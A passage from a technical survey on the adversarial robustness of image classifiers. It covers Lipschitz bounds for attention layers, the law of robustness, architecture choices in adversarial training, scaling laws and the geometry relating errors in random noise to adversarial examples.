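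Rounding errors are harder to rule out. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can round each number by up to about 0.4%. These errors partly cancel, but Brau and colleagues warn that the bound then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline, not just the certification step.

### Attention has no finite Lipschitz constant

Transformers dominate current AI, but their central layer doesn't fit this framework. A transformer splits its input into *tokens*, each a vector, and an attention layer replaces every token with a weighted average over all of them. With the tokens as the rows of $X$ and $d$ as their length, it computes

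$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X W_Q W_K^\top X^\top}{\sqrt d}\right) X W_V .$$

A dot-product self-attention layer multiplies its input by weights that depend partly on that input. Suppose there are three tokens with one number each, 0, $a$ and $-a$, and all the weight matrices equal 1. The first token's output is 0. If that token rises slightly, the weighted average shifts towards $a$ and away from $-a$, and the token's output changes $(1 + 2a^2)/3$ times as fast as its input. This factor is 1 for $a = 1$, 67 for $a = 10$ and 6,667 for $a = 100$. It grows without limit as $a$ increases, so the layer has no finite Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs.

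*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) cites a proof by Castin and colleagues that the Lipschitz constant of self-attention is finite if all tokens stay within a fixed distance of the origin, and argues that real inputs always do. But a constant in the thousands is still nearly useless for certification.

Kim and colleagues proved in 2021 that dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz bound, and replaced the dot product with a negative squared distance. The resulting Lipschitz constant is finite but grows with the number of tokens. LipsFormer, which Qi and colleagues introduced for images in 2023, changes several components. It compares tokens by the angle between their vectors, ignoring the vectors' lengths. Layer normalisation can amplify differences without limit when a token's values are nearly equal, so LipsFormer replaces it with a version that only centres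 the values.

LipsFormer also gives each residual branch a smaller weight. If a transformer has 24 residual branches that are each 2-Lipschitz, adding each branch to its input gives a Lipschitz bound of 3²⁴, or about 280 billion. Taking a weighted average instead, with a weight of 1/24 on each branch, reduces the bound to about 2.7.

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025), by Newhouse and colleagues, derives a bound for a whole transformer, layer by layer. In attention, each token produces a query, a key and a value, the vectors that $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ compute from it. If all of them have norm 1, the attention operation is 1-Lipschitz. Otherwise its bound is

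$$\max\big(1,\; \|v\| \max(\|q\|, \|k\|)\big),$$

where $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the queries, keys and values. Values and keys of norm 10 thus raise the bound to 100, much like the growth with $a^2$ in the example.

These bounds have so far been more useful for stable training than for certification. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) lists several attempts to certify vision transformers and describes attention layers that are exactly 1-Lipschitz. Like the CPL layers, these layers follow the gradient of a convex function, a step that never moves two inputs farther apart. Hu and colleagues took a simpler approach in LipNeXt, replacing attention with pixel shifts.

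## Network size, depth and activation functions

Most image classifiers have no limit on their Lipschitz constant, but their robustness still depends on how many parameters they have, how those are divided among the layers and which activation function they use. The best-known theoretical result about size is from *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021), which proves that a model with too few parameters can't fit noisy labels without becoming steep somewhere.

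### The law of robustness

Take $n$ training inputs of $d$ numbers each, labels between −1 and 1, and a model with $p$ parameters. The law assumes that the parameters are not astronomically large and that a small change in them changes the function only slightly. It also assumes that the labels are noisy, so that part of each label is random even when the input is known. The variance of that part is $\sigma^2$. Finally, the inputs must satisfy *isoperimetry*, which means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant $L$ takes nearly the same value at almost all of them:

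$$P\big(|f(x) - \mathbb{E}f| \ge t\big) \;\le\; 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\right)$$

for some constant $c$. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 have this property, and so do many other distributions. The law also covers mixtures of such distributions.

Under these assumptions, with high probability, every function in the class with a mean squared training error of at most $\sigma^2 - \epsilon$ satisfies

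$$L \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. A training error below $\sigma^2$ means that the function has memorised some of the noise.

The proof starts by bounding the chance that one fixed function fits the data by luck. Suppose the labels are random, half of them 1 and half −1. To fit them, the function has to equal 1 at half of the inputs and −1 at the other half. If the function has Lipschitz constant $L$, isoperimetry implies that at least one of these two values has probability at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. The chance of fitting all $n$ labels is therefore at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, up to logarithmic factors. The chance that any of them fits is then at most about $e^{p - nd/L^2}$, which is tiny unless $L^2$ is at least about $nd/p$.

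The bound is close to the best possible. One can fit any labels by placing a smooth bump at each training input, with the label as its height. $L$ stays moderate if the inputs are far enough apart, and storing the inputs and labels takes $n(d+1)$ parameters.

For a network with $D$ layers, the general bound has $Dp$ in place of $p$. Bubeck and Sellke show that the factor $D$, which seems to favour depth, almost disappears if the product of the layers' spectral norms stays moderate, as Parseval training is meant to ensure. The law also applies to a small network trained to imitate a large one.

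### What the law implies for real images

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so $nd \approx 1.5 \times 10^8$. If we ignore constant factors, a model needs about 154 million parameters to fit noisy labels with a Lipschitz constant near 1. With 1.5 million parameters, the Lipschitz constant would have to be about 10.

However, *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates a version of the original bound with an explicit factor of 1/512. With $c = 1$, the theorem then guarantees at most about 0.02 for the smaller model, not 10. The law describes how the requirement grows with the data, but engineers can't use it to calculate how large a particular network must be.

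The scale of the inputs also matters, because the law is stated for inputs with a typical length of 1. A half-brightness CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of about 27.7, so the usual perturbation of 0.5 is 1/55 of its length. If the correct score is 1 and the boundary is at 0, a Lipschitz constant of 55 is small enough to certify that distance. Setting $\sqrt{nd/p} = 55$ gives $p \approx 50{,}000$, or one parameter per image. So even without the factor of 1/512, the law does not rule out robustness at the usual perturbation size for any network researchers would use.

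Neighbouring pixels are also strongly related, so real images vary in far fewer than $d$ independent ways. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with this smaller *effective dimension* in place of $d$, and cite estimates of just over 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. If CIFAR-10 had an effective dimension of 40, the requirement would fall from 154 million parameters to 2 million.

Bubeck and Sellke's prediction for ImageNet depends heavily on the effective dimension of the data. They assume it is about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values, count 14 million images, and conclude that robust models may need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks that researchers had trained for robustness had between 100 million and 1 billion. With an effective dimension of 40, the same calculation gives 560 million, which is within that range. They call this discussion highly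 speculative and warn that data confined to a small region can behave as if it had more dimensions.

The noise assumption is equally hard to apply to photographs, because few CIFAR-10 labels are random in the sense it requires. Without noise, the labels could follow a smooth rule that a small model can express, and no lower bound on size would hold. Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating the hard part of the task, the errors that a reasonably good model still makes, as the noise. The law does not apply to a model whose training stops before it fits the noise.

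*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes the assumption about the inputs, and *Four Extensions* covers models with several outputs, such as the ten scores of a CIFAR-10 classifier. In all these results, smoothness requires size, but a large network is not necessarily smooth. For example, multiplying the last layer of a billion-parameter network by 1,000 makes the network 1,000 times steeper without adding a parameter.

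### Capacity under adversarial training

To test whether larger networks are more robust, Mądry and colleagues started with a small convolutional network for MNIST and kept doubling its size. The first version had two filters in its first layer, four in its second and 64 fully connected units. On CIFAR-10, they compared a residual network with a version ten times as wide.

The smallest networks could learn to classify clean digits, but when trained on PGD examples with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, they gave every image the same label. As the networks grew, the loss on adversarial examples fell. Mądry and colleagues argue that larger networks help because a robust classifier has to separate the boxes of allowed perturbations around the data points, rather than just the points, and this can require a much more complicated boundary. Bubeck and Sellke read the MNIST plot as showing that robust accuracy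 jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million.

With ordinary training, larger networks were more robust only to one-step attacks, especially when the perturbations were small. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) widened a seven-layer network and found that the apparent benefit of capacity disappeared under Carlini and Wagner's attack. By contrast, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46.8% accuracy under that attack, slightly more than under PGD.

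*Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) objects that the networks of Mądry and colleagues left much of their capacity unused, and calls extra capacity a liability. But unused filters at the end of training don't show that a smaller network could have learned the same function, and because the smallest networks failed, capacity seems to matter during training.

### Smooth activation functions

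The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, suspected that this jump harms adversarial training, which uses gradients both to create the perturbed images and to update the weights. They trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer residual network, on ImageNet with one-step attacks of up to 4/255, and tested it with a 200-step PGD attack.

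Their most informative experiment left ReLU in place when the network computed its scores, but used the derivative of a smooth function when it computed gradients. That function, parametric softplus, is

$$\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\log(1 + e^{\alpha x}), \quad \text{with derivative} \quad \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha x}},$$

where $\alpha = 10$ makes the curve close to ReLU. The last two rows of the table use a smooth function throughout.

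| Activation during training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| ReLU, smooth gradients for the attack | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| ReLU, smooth gradients for the weight updates | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| ReLU, smooth gradients for both | 68.9% | 36.9% |
| SmoothReLU | 69.4% | 40.3% |
| SiLU | 69.7% | 42.3% |

Using parametric softplus throughout gave 38.7%, 5.7 points more than ReLU. Smooth gradients alone gave 3.9 of those points, and the finished network was still an ordinary ReLU network, so about two-thirds of the gain came from better training.

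SiLU computes $x$ times the sigmoid of $x$ and, unlike ReLU, responds to negative inputs. To check whether this explained its advantage, Xie and colleagues designed SmoothReLU, which is zero for all negative inputs, and it kept most of the gain. They also tested ELU, which is smooth only when its parameter is 1. ELU lost 7.9 points when they raised the parameter to 2, which introduced a jump in the slope, whereas a variant that stays smooth lost only 0.5.

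A Lipschitz bound would have pointed the wrong way here. The slope of SiLU reaches about 1.1, so ten SiLU layers can raise the computed bound by a factor of 2.6, while ReLU layers leave it unchanged. (In strictly 1-Lipschitz networks the objection to ReLU is different: it blocks gradients, which GroupSort avoids.)

The size of the benefit depends on the training set-up. On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network and AutoAttack, softplus added 2.3 points, but SiLU and ELU reduced robustness and raised the error on the training set. In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested SiLU in a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the same perturbation limit as Xie and colleagues, but with a different training schedule and only ten steps of PGD. SiLU added 3.5 points, compared with 9.3 for Xie and colleagues.

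Xie and colleagues also compared changing the activation function with enlarging the network. Tripling the depth of the ReLU network raised its accuracy under PGD to 39.4%, still below the 42.3% of the original-sized network with SiLU. The two changes work well together. A network three times deeper and four times wider, with SiLU and larger images, reached 51.2%.

### Where to put the layers

Parameters are more useful in some parts of a network than in others. Residual networks consist of stages, and the image representation becomes coarser from one stage to the next. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) started from a wide residual network with three stages of five blocks each. They independently set the number of blocks in each stage to 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and adversarially trained all 125 combinations on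 CIFAR-10.

The most robust network had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages and reached about 54% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. It had half the parameters of the standard design, which ranked 45th. Among networks with about 20 million parameters, accuracy varied by around 6 points, and some did better than networks with more than 80 million. Narrowing the last stage to 40% of its width worked about as well as making it shallower. Removing blocks from either of the first two stages reduced robustness.

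Huang and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between capacity and the Lipschitz constant. For layers of width $h_j$ with random Gaussian weights of standard deviation $\sigma_j$, they bound the expected Lipschitz constant by

$$\prod_j \big(\sqrt{h_{j-1}} + \sqrt{h_j}\big)\,\sigma_j ,$$

which grows with width and, if each factor exceeds 1, with depth. This is weak support for the explanation. Trained weights are not independent random numbers, and common initialisations make $\sigma_j$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{h_{j-1}}$, which cancels the effect of width when all layers are equally wide. The bound also doesn't explain why capacity helps in the early stages but hurts in the last.

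Later searches also favored making the last stage of the network shallower than the others. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) trained networks with 343 depth settings and 512 width settings on CIFAR-10, and recommends stage depths in the ratio 2:2:1 and widths in the ratio 2:2.5:1. For the same amount of computation, deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones. *RobArch* (2023) arrived at stages of 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks, compared with 3, 4, 6 and 3 in the standard ResNet-50. It also found that combining the best individual settings could make a network less robust.

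Peng and colleagues measure the balance between width and depth by dividing each stage's width by its depth and averaging over all stages except the last. In randomly sampled ImageNet networks, ratios between 7.5 and 13.5 worked best, whereas ResNet-50 has a ratio of 32. Keeping the ratio in the best range, together with smooth activations and two other changes, raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a 101-layer network from 39.8% to 46.3% at a perturbation size of 4/255. On CIFAR-10, the same principles raised a large network's accuracy by only 1.3 points, from 65.0%.

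Theory gives no simple rule for how depth or width affects robustness. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) prove in *Robustness in deep learning* that width reduces average robustness when a network has too few parameters for its data, and improves it when the network has more than enough. In *lazy* training, where the weights barely move from their starting values, depth helps with LeCun initialisation and hurts with He initialisation, which has twice the variance. This may be partly because LeCun initialisation makes signals in a ReLU network weaker with each layer, so a deeper network starts out less sensitive to its input. These results concern average perturbations, so they don't establish how width and depth affect robustness to adversarial attacks.

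### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Published transformers and convolutional networks differ in size, data and training methods as well as architecture, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of architecture. Peng and colleagues isolated one architectural difference, the *stem*, which shrinks the image before the main layers process it. A vision transformer's stem typically cuts the image into separate patches, while a convolutional stem slides overlapping filters across it.

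| Stem in an adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Standard convolutional stem | 56.1% | 30.6% |
| 4 × 4 patches, no overlap | 55.4% | 31.7% |
| 4 × 4 patches, moved 2 pixels at a time | 56.6% | 32.8% |
| 4 × 4 patches, moved 1 pixel at a time | 56.7% | 33.2% |
| Convolutional stem that shrinks the image later | 57.1% | 33.1% |

Overlap and shrinking the image more gradually both help. But every network in the table is convolutional, and either stem also works in a transformer, so the experiment doesn't show whether attention makes a network more or less robust. Attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, but that doesn't resolve this either, because the constant concerns all possible inputs rather than small changes to real images.

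### Architecture without adversarial training

The gains from activations, stage depths and stems were all measured by comparing adversarially trained networks. With adversarial training, Xie and colleagues' ResNet-50 classified 48.7% of images correctly under a single-step attack, compared with only 16.9% without it. Huang and colleagues cite a study of ordinary training in which architectures found by automated search were more robust than hand-designed ones on small, simple datasets but less robust on larger ones.

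Ordinary architectural choices therefore seem to matter mainly because they help adversarial training succeed. The smooth-gradient experiment is the most direct evidence, since it improved robustness without changing the finished network's activation function. The stage experiments are harder to interpret because a small last stage might make the network inherently less sensitive, or it might only make adversarial training easier.

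### Scaling laws and the 90% plateau

If size helps adversarial training, how far could more of it go? Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained wide residual networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas for the loss. With perfect image quality, the main one reduces to

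$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E ,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and $E$ is the loss that remains however large both become. The fitted values imply that $N$ and $D$ should grow at roughly the same rate.

By this standard, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. It had 267 million parameters and 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. With the same amount of computation, a network of 79 million parameters trained on more images reached 71.6%. The law of robustness suggests 154 million parameters for CIFAR-10, but that number has no visible significance here, since the network below it did better than the one above it.

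Bartoldson and colleagues' best network trained on 500 million images and reached 73.7% accuracy under attack and 93.7% on clean images. The most robust model in Bunzel's 2026 tally is only 1.6 points ahead. The formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the best network used. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this would take 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. An extrapolation that long is fragile, and it assumes wide residual networks and current training methods, but it suggests that scale alone is not a practical route.

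To find out why accuracy might level off below 100%, three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network. If people labelled all the other images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original class. For 39% of these, most of the human raters chose the same wrong label as the network.

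Three raters from the research team are a small and not very independent sample, and the attack targeted the network rather than the people. Still, the study shows that some of the errors counted against robust networks are not errors. Removing the invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%, so the gap is still about 17 points.

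## Why small adversarial perturbations exist where random noise causes errors

Random noise usually does less damage than an adversarial perturbation of the same size, as Szegedy and colleagues found on MNIST. Most of this gap follows from the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. The same geometry links a network's error rate under random noise to the distance between an input and the nearest error.

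### How random changes cancel

Suppose a linear score for CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 weights of 0.01 each. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1 typically moves each pixel value by about 0.1, which changes the score by about 0.001 per value. These changes have random signs, so they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 0.001 × √3072 ≈ 0.055. An attacker who moves every value by 0.1 in the harmful direction changes the score by 0.001 × 3072 ≈ 3.07. Both perturbations have a length of about 5.54.

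Suppose the input has $d$ values and the score has gradient $w$. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each value has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt d$ and changes the score by about $\sigma\|w\|_2$. A perturbation of the same length along $w$ changes the score by $\sigma\sqrt d\,\|w\|_2$, which is $\sqrt d$ times as much. This factor is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for a 224 × 224 colour image. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard proved this rule for linear classifiers in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) and offered it as an explanation of what Szegedy and colleagues had seen.

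Small noise typically changes a vector of scores with Jacobian $J$ by about $\sigma\|J\|_F$, while the worst perturbation of the same length changes it by $\sigma\sqrt d\,\|J\|_2$. With ten scores, the Frobenius norm is at most √10 times the spectral norm, so on CIFAR-10 the worst perturbation changes the scores between 17.5 and 55 times as much as typical noise. A penalty on the Frobenius norm of the network's Jacobian therefore directly limits the average effect of small noise. It limits the effect of the worst perturbation only indirectly, because the spectral norm can't exceed the Frobenius norm.

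### Boundaries that are almost flat

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the rule to nonlinear classifiers and to attackers who can only use perturbations inside a randomly chosen $m$-dimensional subspace. With $m = 1$ the attacker is limited to a single random line, and with $m = d$ there is no restriction.

For a linear classifier, the attacker can use only the part of the gradient that lies in the subspace. On average, a random subspace captures a share $m/d$ of a vector's squared length. The usable gradient is therefore shorter by a factor of about $\sqrt{m/d}$, and the shortest perturbation $r_S$ in the subspace is longer than the shortest one overall, $r^*$, by the inverse factor:

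$$\|r_S\|_2 \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\|r^*\|_2 .$$

An attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions, or 31 out of 3,072, needs a perturbation only ten times longer than the shortest adversarial one. Noise that is almost entirely random is therefore still dangerous if it is slightly adversarial.

The theorem bounds the ratio with high probability. When $m$ is at least 250, the bounds are within about 15% of $\sqrt{d/m}$. For a single random line ($m=1$), the same settings give bounds of $0.31\sqrt d$ and $33\sqrt d$. The upper bound is so large because a line can run almost parallel to the boundary and meet it only far away.

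The nonlinear version requires a boundary with low curvature. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the largest ball that touches the boundary at a point and stays on one side of it. Even in the most favourable case, the ball's radius must be at least $5d/m$ times the distance from the image to the boundary. The minimum is 500 times that distance for a subspace with 1% of the input's dimensions, and about 15,000 times for a single random direction on CIFAR-10.

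These conditions are strict, and a ReLU network violates them at any corner of its boundary, where no ball fits. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) requires only that the boundary near the image lie between two parallel planes. This weaker condition allows small corners.

The analysis also covers noise that is stronger in some directions than in others. For Gaussian noise with covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and a total variance of 1, the factor $\sqrt d$ becomes $\|w\|_2 / \|\Sigma^{1/2} w\|_2$. If the noise varies only along the gradient, this factor is 1 and the attacker has no advantage over random noise.

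Experimental results matched the predictions closely. Fawzi and colleagues attacked four networks, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each and random subspaces with between a quarter and a hundredth of the input dimensions. In every case, the average ratio was within 10% of $\sqrt{d/m}$. They also built perturbations for one image by combining the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes. These combinations formed a subspace with 228 times fewer dimensions than the image, yet it contained an imperceptible perturbation that made the network classify the image as a pineapple.

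Franceschi and colleagues used the rule to predict how coarsely one could round an image's colours before the VGG-19 network changed its label. Most ImageNet images kept their label with only 3 bits, although the rounding visibly degraded them.

### From an error rate to a distance

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, reverse the calculation: they start from the errors that noise causes and predict how close the nearest error is. Suppose that the errors around an image fill a half-space, meaning everything beyond a flat boundary at distance $D$. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and it follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The error rate in noise is therefore $\mu = \Phi(-D/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal value falls below $t$.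 Solving for the distance gives

$$D = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01) \approx -2.33$, so the nearest error is 0.23 from the clean image. A typical noisy CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away, about 24 times as far. The dimension affects the length of the noise but not the distance given by the formula. With three input values instead of 3,072, a typical noisy point would be 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error.

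To test this on real networks, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which the network erred 1% of the time on each test image, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. They tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, some in the ordinary way and some on noisy images, as well as the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. Most results fell close to the straight line that the formula predicts. A flat boundary and the errors in noise are therefore enough to explain roughly how close the adversarial examples were.

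The adversarially trained network departed furthest from the line, with its nearest errors farther away than its performance in noise would suggest. Training on noise and adversarial training both increased the tolerable noise level and the distance to the nearest error, but training on noise had more effect on the noise level and adversarial training had more effect on the distance. PGD can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter, but the search stopped at a distance of 1, which could hide part of the adversarially trained network's advantage.

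### Large regions instead of small pockets

*How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes an early explanation that places adversarial images in regions the data distribution almost never reaches. If these regions were small, isolated pockets of error surrounded by correctly classified images, noise with σ = 0.1 would almost never hit a pocket 0.23 away from a CIFAR-10 image, because noisy images lie about 5.5 from the original. The error rate in noise would then have no particular relation to the distance to the nearest error.

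One experiment by Ford and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the idea that errors lie in scattered pockets. They took a CIFAR-10 image that the network misclassified about 1.7% of the time when noise with σ = 0.05 was added. The half-space formula puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.11, and PGD found one at 0.12. They also averaged many of the noisy versions that the network got wrong. Each was about 2.8 from the clean image, but their average was only 0.33 away and the network still misclassified it. Averaging cancels the random parts of the noise and leaves what the errors have in common, which for a half-space is the direction toward the boundary. Errors in pockets scattered around the image would average to a point close to the clean image.

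Ford and colleagues also drew two-dimensional slices through a clean image, an error from noise and an error from an attack. In their main examples, both errors belonged to one connected region with a nearly straight edge. In one, noise with σ = 0.04 produced the label "frog" 0.21% of the time, which implies a distance of 0.115 to the edge, and the attack found such an error at a distance of 0.159. (The paper prints a prediction of 0.081, which would match an error rate of 2.1%.) Other slices fit this pattern less well, including one where the attack and the noise led to different labels.

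### A bound for any error set

The *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality* yields a related result without assuming that the boundary is flat. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an image, and let $E$ be any set of errors that the noisy image hits with probability μ, where μ is below one half. For any distance ε,

$$P\big(\text{distance to } E \le \varepsilon\big) \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

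If $\varepsilon = -\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, the right-hand side is $\Phi(0) = 1/2$, so at least half of the noisy images lie within $\varepsilon$ of an error. Equality holds for a half-space, so a flat boundary keeps noisy images as far from errors as possible for a given error rate. Similarly, a disc has the shortest perimeter of any plane shape with the same area.

For an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is thus at most 0.23, whatever the network. The clean image can be much farther from any error. For example, if a classifier were right about everything within 5.71 of a clean CIFAR-10 image and wrong about everything beyond, noise with σ = 0.1 would still cause errors 1% of the time. A typical noisy image would be about 0.17 from an error, while the clean image would be 5.71 from one. For clean images, the link between noise and adversarial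 examples therefore depends on the measured flatness of real decision boundaries, because the inequality alone does not prove it.

Ford and colleagues measured how close five networks come to the bound by making 1,000 noisy versions of each test image and attacking each version with 200 steps of PGD. All five were close. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network's nearest errors were farther from the noisy images, which Ford and colleagues attribute mainly to its lower error rate in noise.

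### What a noise test can prove

The inequality also implies that errors in noise must be rare if noisy images are to be far from them. The table gives the maximum error rate for σ = 0.1.

| Error rate in noise | Largest possible median distance to an error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
| 3 in 10 million | 0.50 |
| 8 in $10^{24}$ | 1.00 |

A median distance of 0.5, the usual ℓ2 limit on CIFAR-10, requires an error rate below about 3 in 10 million. An ordinary noise test can't establish that. If a network classifies 10,000 noisy versions of an image without a mistake, we can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the median distance could be at most 0.34. In practice, networks err far more often. Ford and colleagues trained one on noise with σ = 0.1, and for about 40% of test images it still misclassified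 at least 1 in 1,000 noisy versions.

Even an extremely small error rate wouldn't guarantee robustness, because the inequality gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error. Errors could form very thin sheets that pass close to every noisy image but fill almost no volume.

Sutton and colleagues studied how well noise hides adversarial weaknesses. If a flat boundary is at distance ε and one samples perturbations uniformly from a ball of radius δ, they prove that the chance of crossing the boundary is at most

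$$\tfrac12\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

For CIFAR-10 and a ball ten times as large as the distance to the boundary, this is about 1 in 10 million.

On three datasets of small images, they trained a separate network for each pair of classes and attacked every image. For each image on which the attack succeeded, they then tried 2,000 random perturbations, up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long as the adversarial one. The last three columns of the table show the percentage of these images for which at least one random perturbation caused an error. All figures are medians over the pairs of consecutively numbered classes.

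| Test images | Fooled by the attack | Up to 2 times as long | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96 | 0.17 | 2.57 | 40.57 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53.01 | 0.09 | 13.35 | 57.43 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 77.00 | 0.36 | 5.1 | 36.07 |

On ImageNet, where inputs have 49 times as many dimensions as in CIFAR-10, perturbations up to ten times as long revealed only 2.5% of the weaknesses in one pre-trained network and 1.4% in another.

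Random noise was poor at exposing errors, but much better than it would be if the decision boundary were flat. The bound for CIFAR-10 implies that 2,000 noise samples, each ten times as long as the adversarial perturbation, should expose errors on at most about 1 image in 5,000, but they did so on 40.57% of images. Much of this gap may come from the attack, which searched along a single gradient-based direction and so probably overestimated the distance to the nearest error. Even with a flat boundary, an overestimate by a factor of 1.6 would be enough to explain the CIFAR-10 figure.

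Sutton and colleagues find that noise misses adversarial weaknesses, while Ford and colleagues find that errors in noise predict them. These results seem to conflict mostly because the two papers hold different quantities fixed. Ford and colleagues fix the noise per pixel, so its total length grows with $\sqrt d$ and the error rate depends only on $D/\sigma$. Sutton and colleagues fix the total length relative to the distance, so as the dimension grows, the noise per pixel shrinks and the chance of an error falls exponentially.

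They also explain how a classifier can be accurate when almost all its data lie near the boundary. For example, suppose two classes are each spread evenly over a ball of radius 1, with centres 0.1 apart. In three dimensions the balls would overlap almost completely, but in 10,000 dimensions a flat boundary halfway between the centres misclassifies fewer than 2 points in a million. Nearly every point is about 0.05 from that boundary, because a random point in such a ball hardly deviates from the centre in any given direction. A perturbation aimed straight at the boundary changes the label of most points if it is a little longer than 0.05, while a random perturbation of length 1 does so about twice in 10,000 attempts.

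### Are the two kinds of error one phenomenon?

Ford and colleagues go beyond the geometric argument and call adversarial examples and errors in noise "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon". To support this, they tested several published ImageNet defences that had relied on gradient masking and that other researchers had already broken. The defences compressed the image, reduced its colour depth, removed noise from it, or randomly resized and padded it. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A noise test needs no attack and very little computation, and it would have cast doubt on all these defences before publication.

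The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues is a clear exception. It resists perturbations of up to 0.3 per pixel, but Ford and colleagues found it less accurate than an ordinary network under most kinds of noise.

| Test images | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Pepper noise, 20% of pixels | 81.4% | 27.5% |
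| Noise in the data's 100 main directions | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Random smooth shifts of the pixels | 89.5% | 93.2% |

The network appears to have learned to threshold its input. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so a cut-off at 0.5, say, removes any change of up to 0.3. Gaussian noise is not limited to 0.3. With σ = 0.3, it pushes a black pixel past 0.5 about 5% of the time, which means more than 30 wrong pixels in a mostly black image of 784 pixels. A defence can therefore fail a noise test even though it works under the ℓ∞ limit it was designed for. This is consistent with the isoperimetric inequality, which concerns ℓ2 distances from noisy images.

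Real boundaries also aren't flat in every direction. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) shows slices near a single image where the boundary is strongly curved and others where it is almost straight. In slices along two random directions, the boundary is usually far from the image. The slices that Fawzi and colleagues used to support their assumption each contained a random direction, so they could easily miss a few strongly curved directions.

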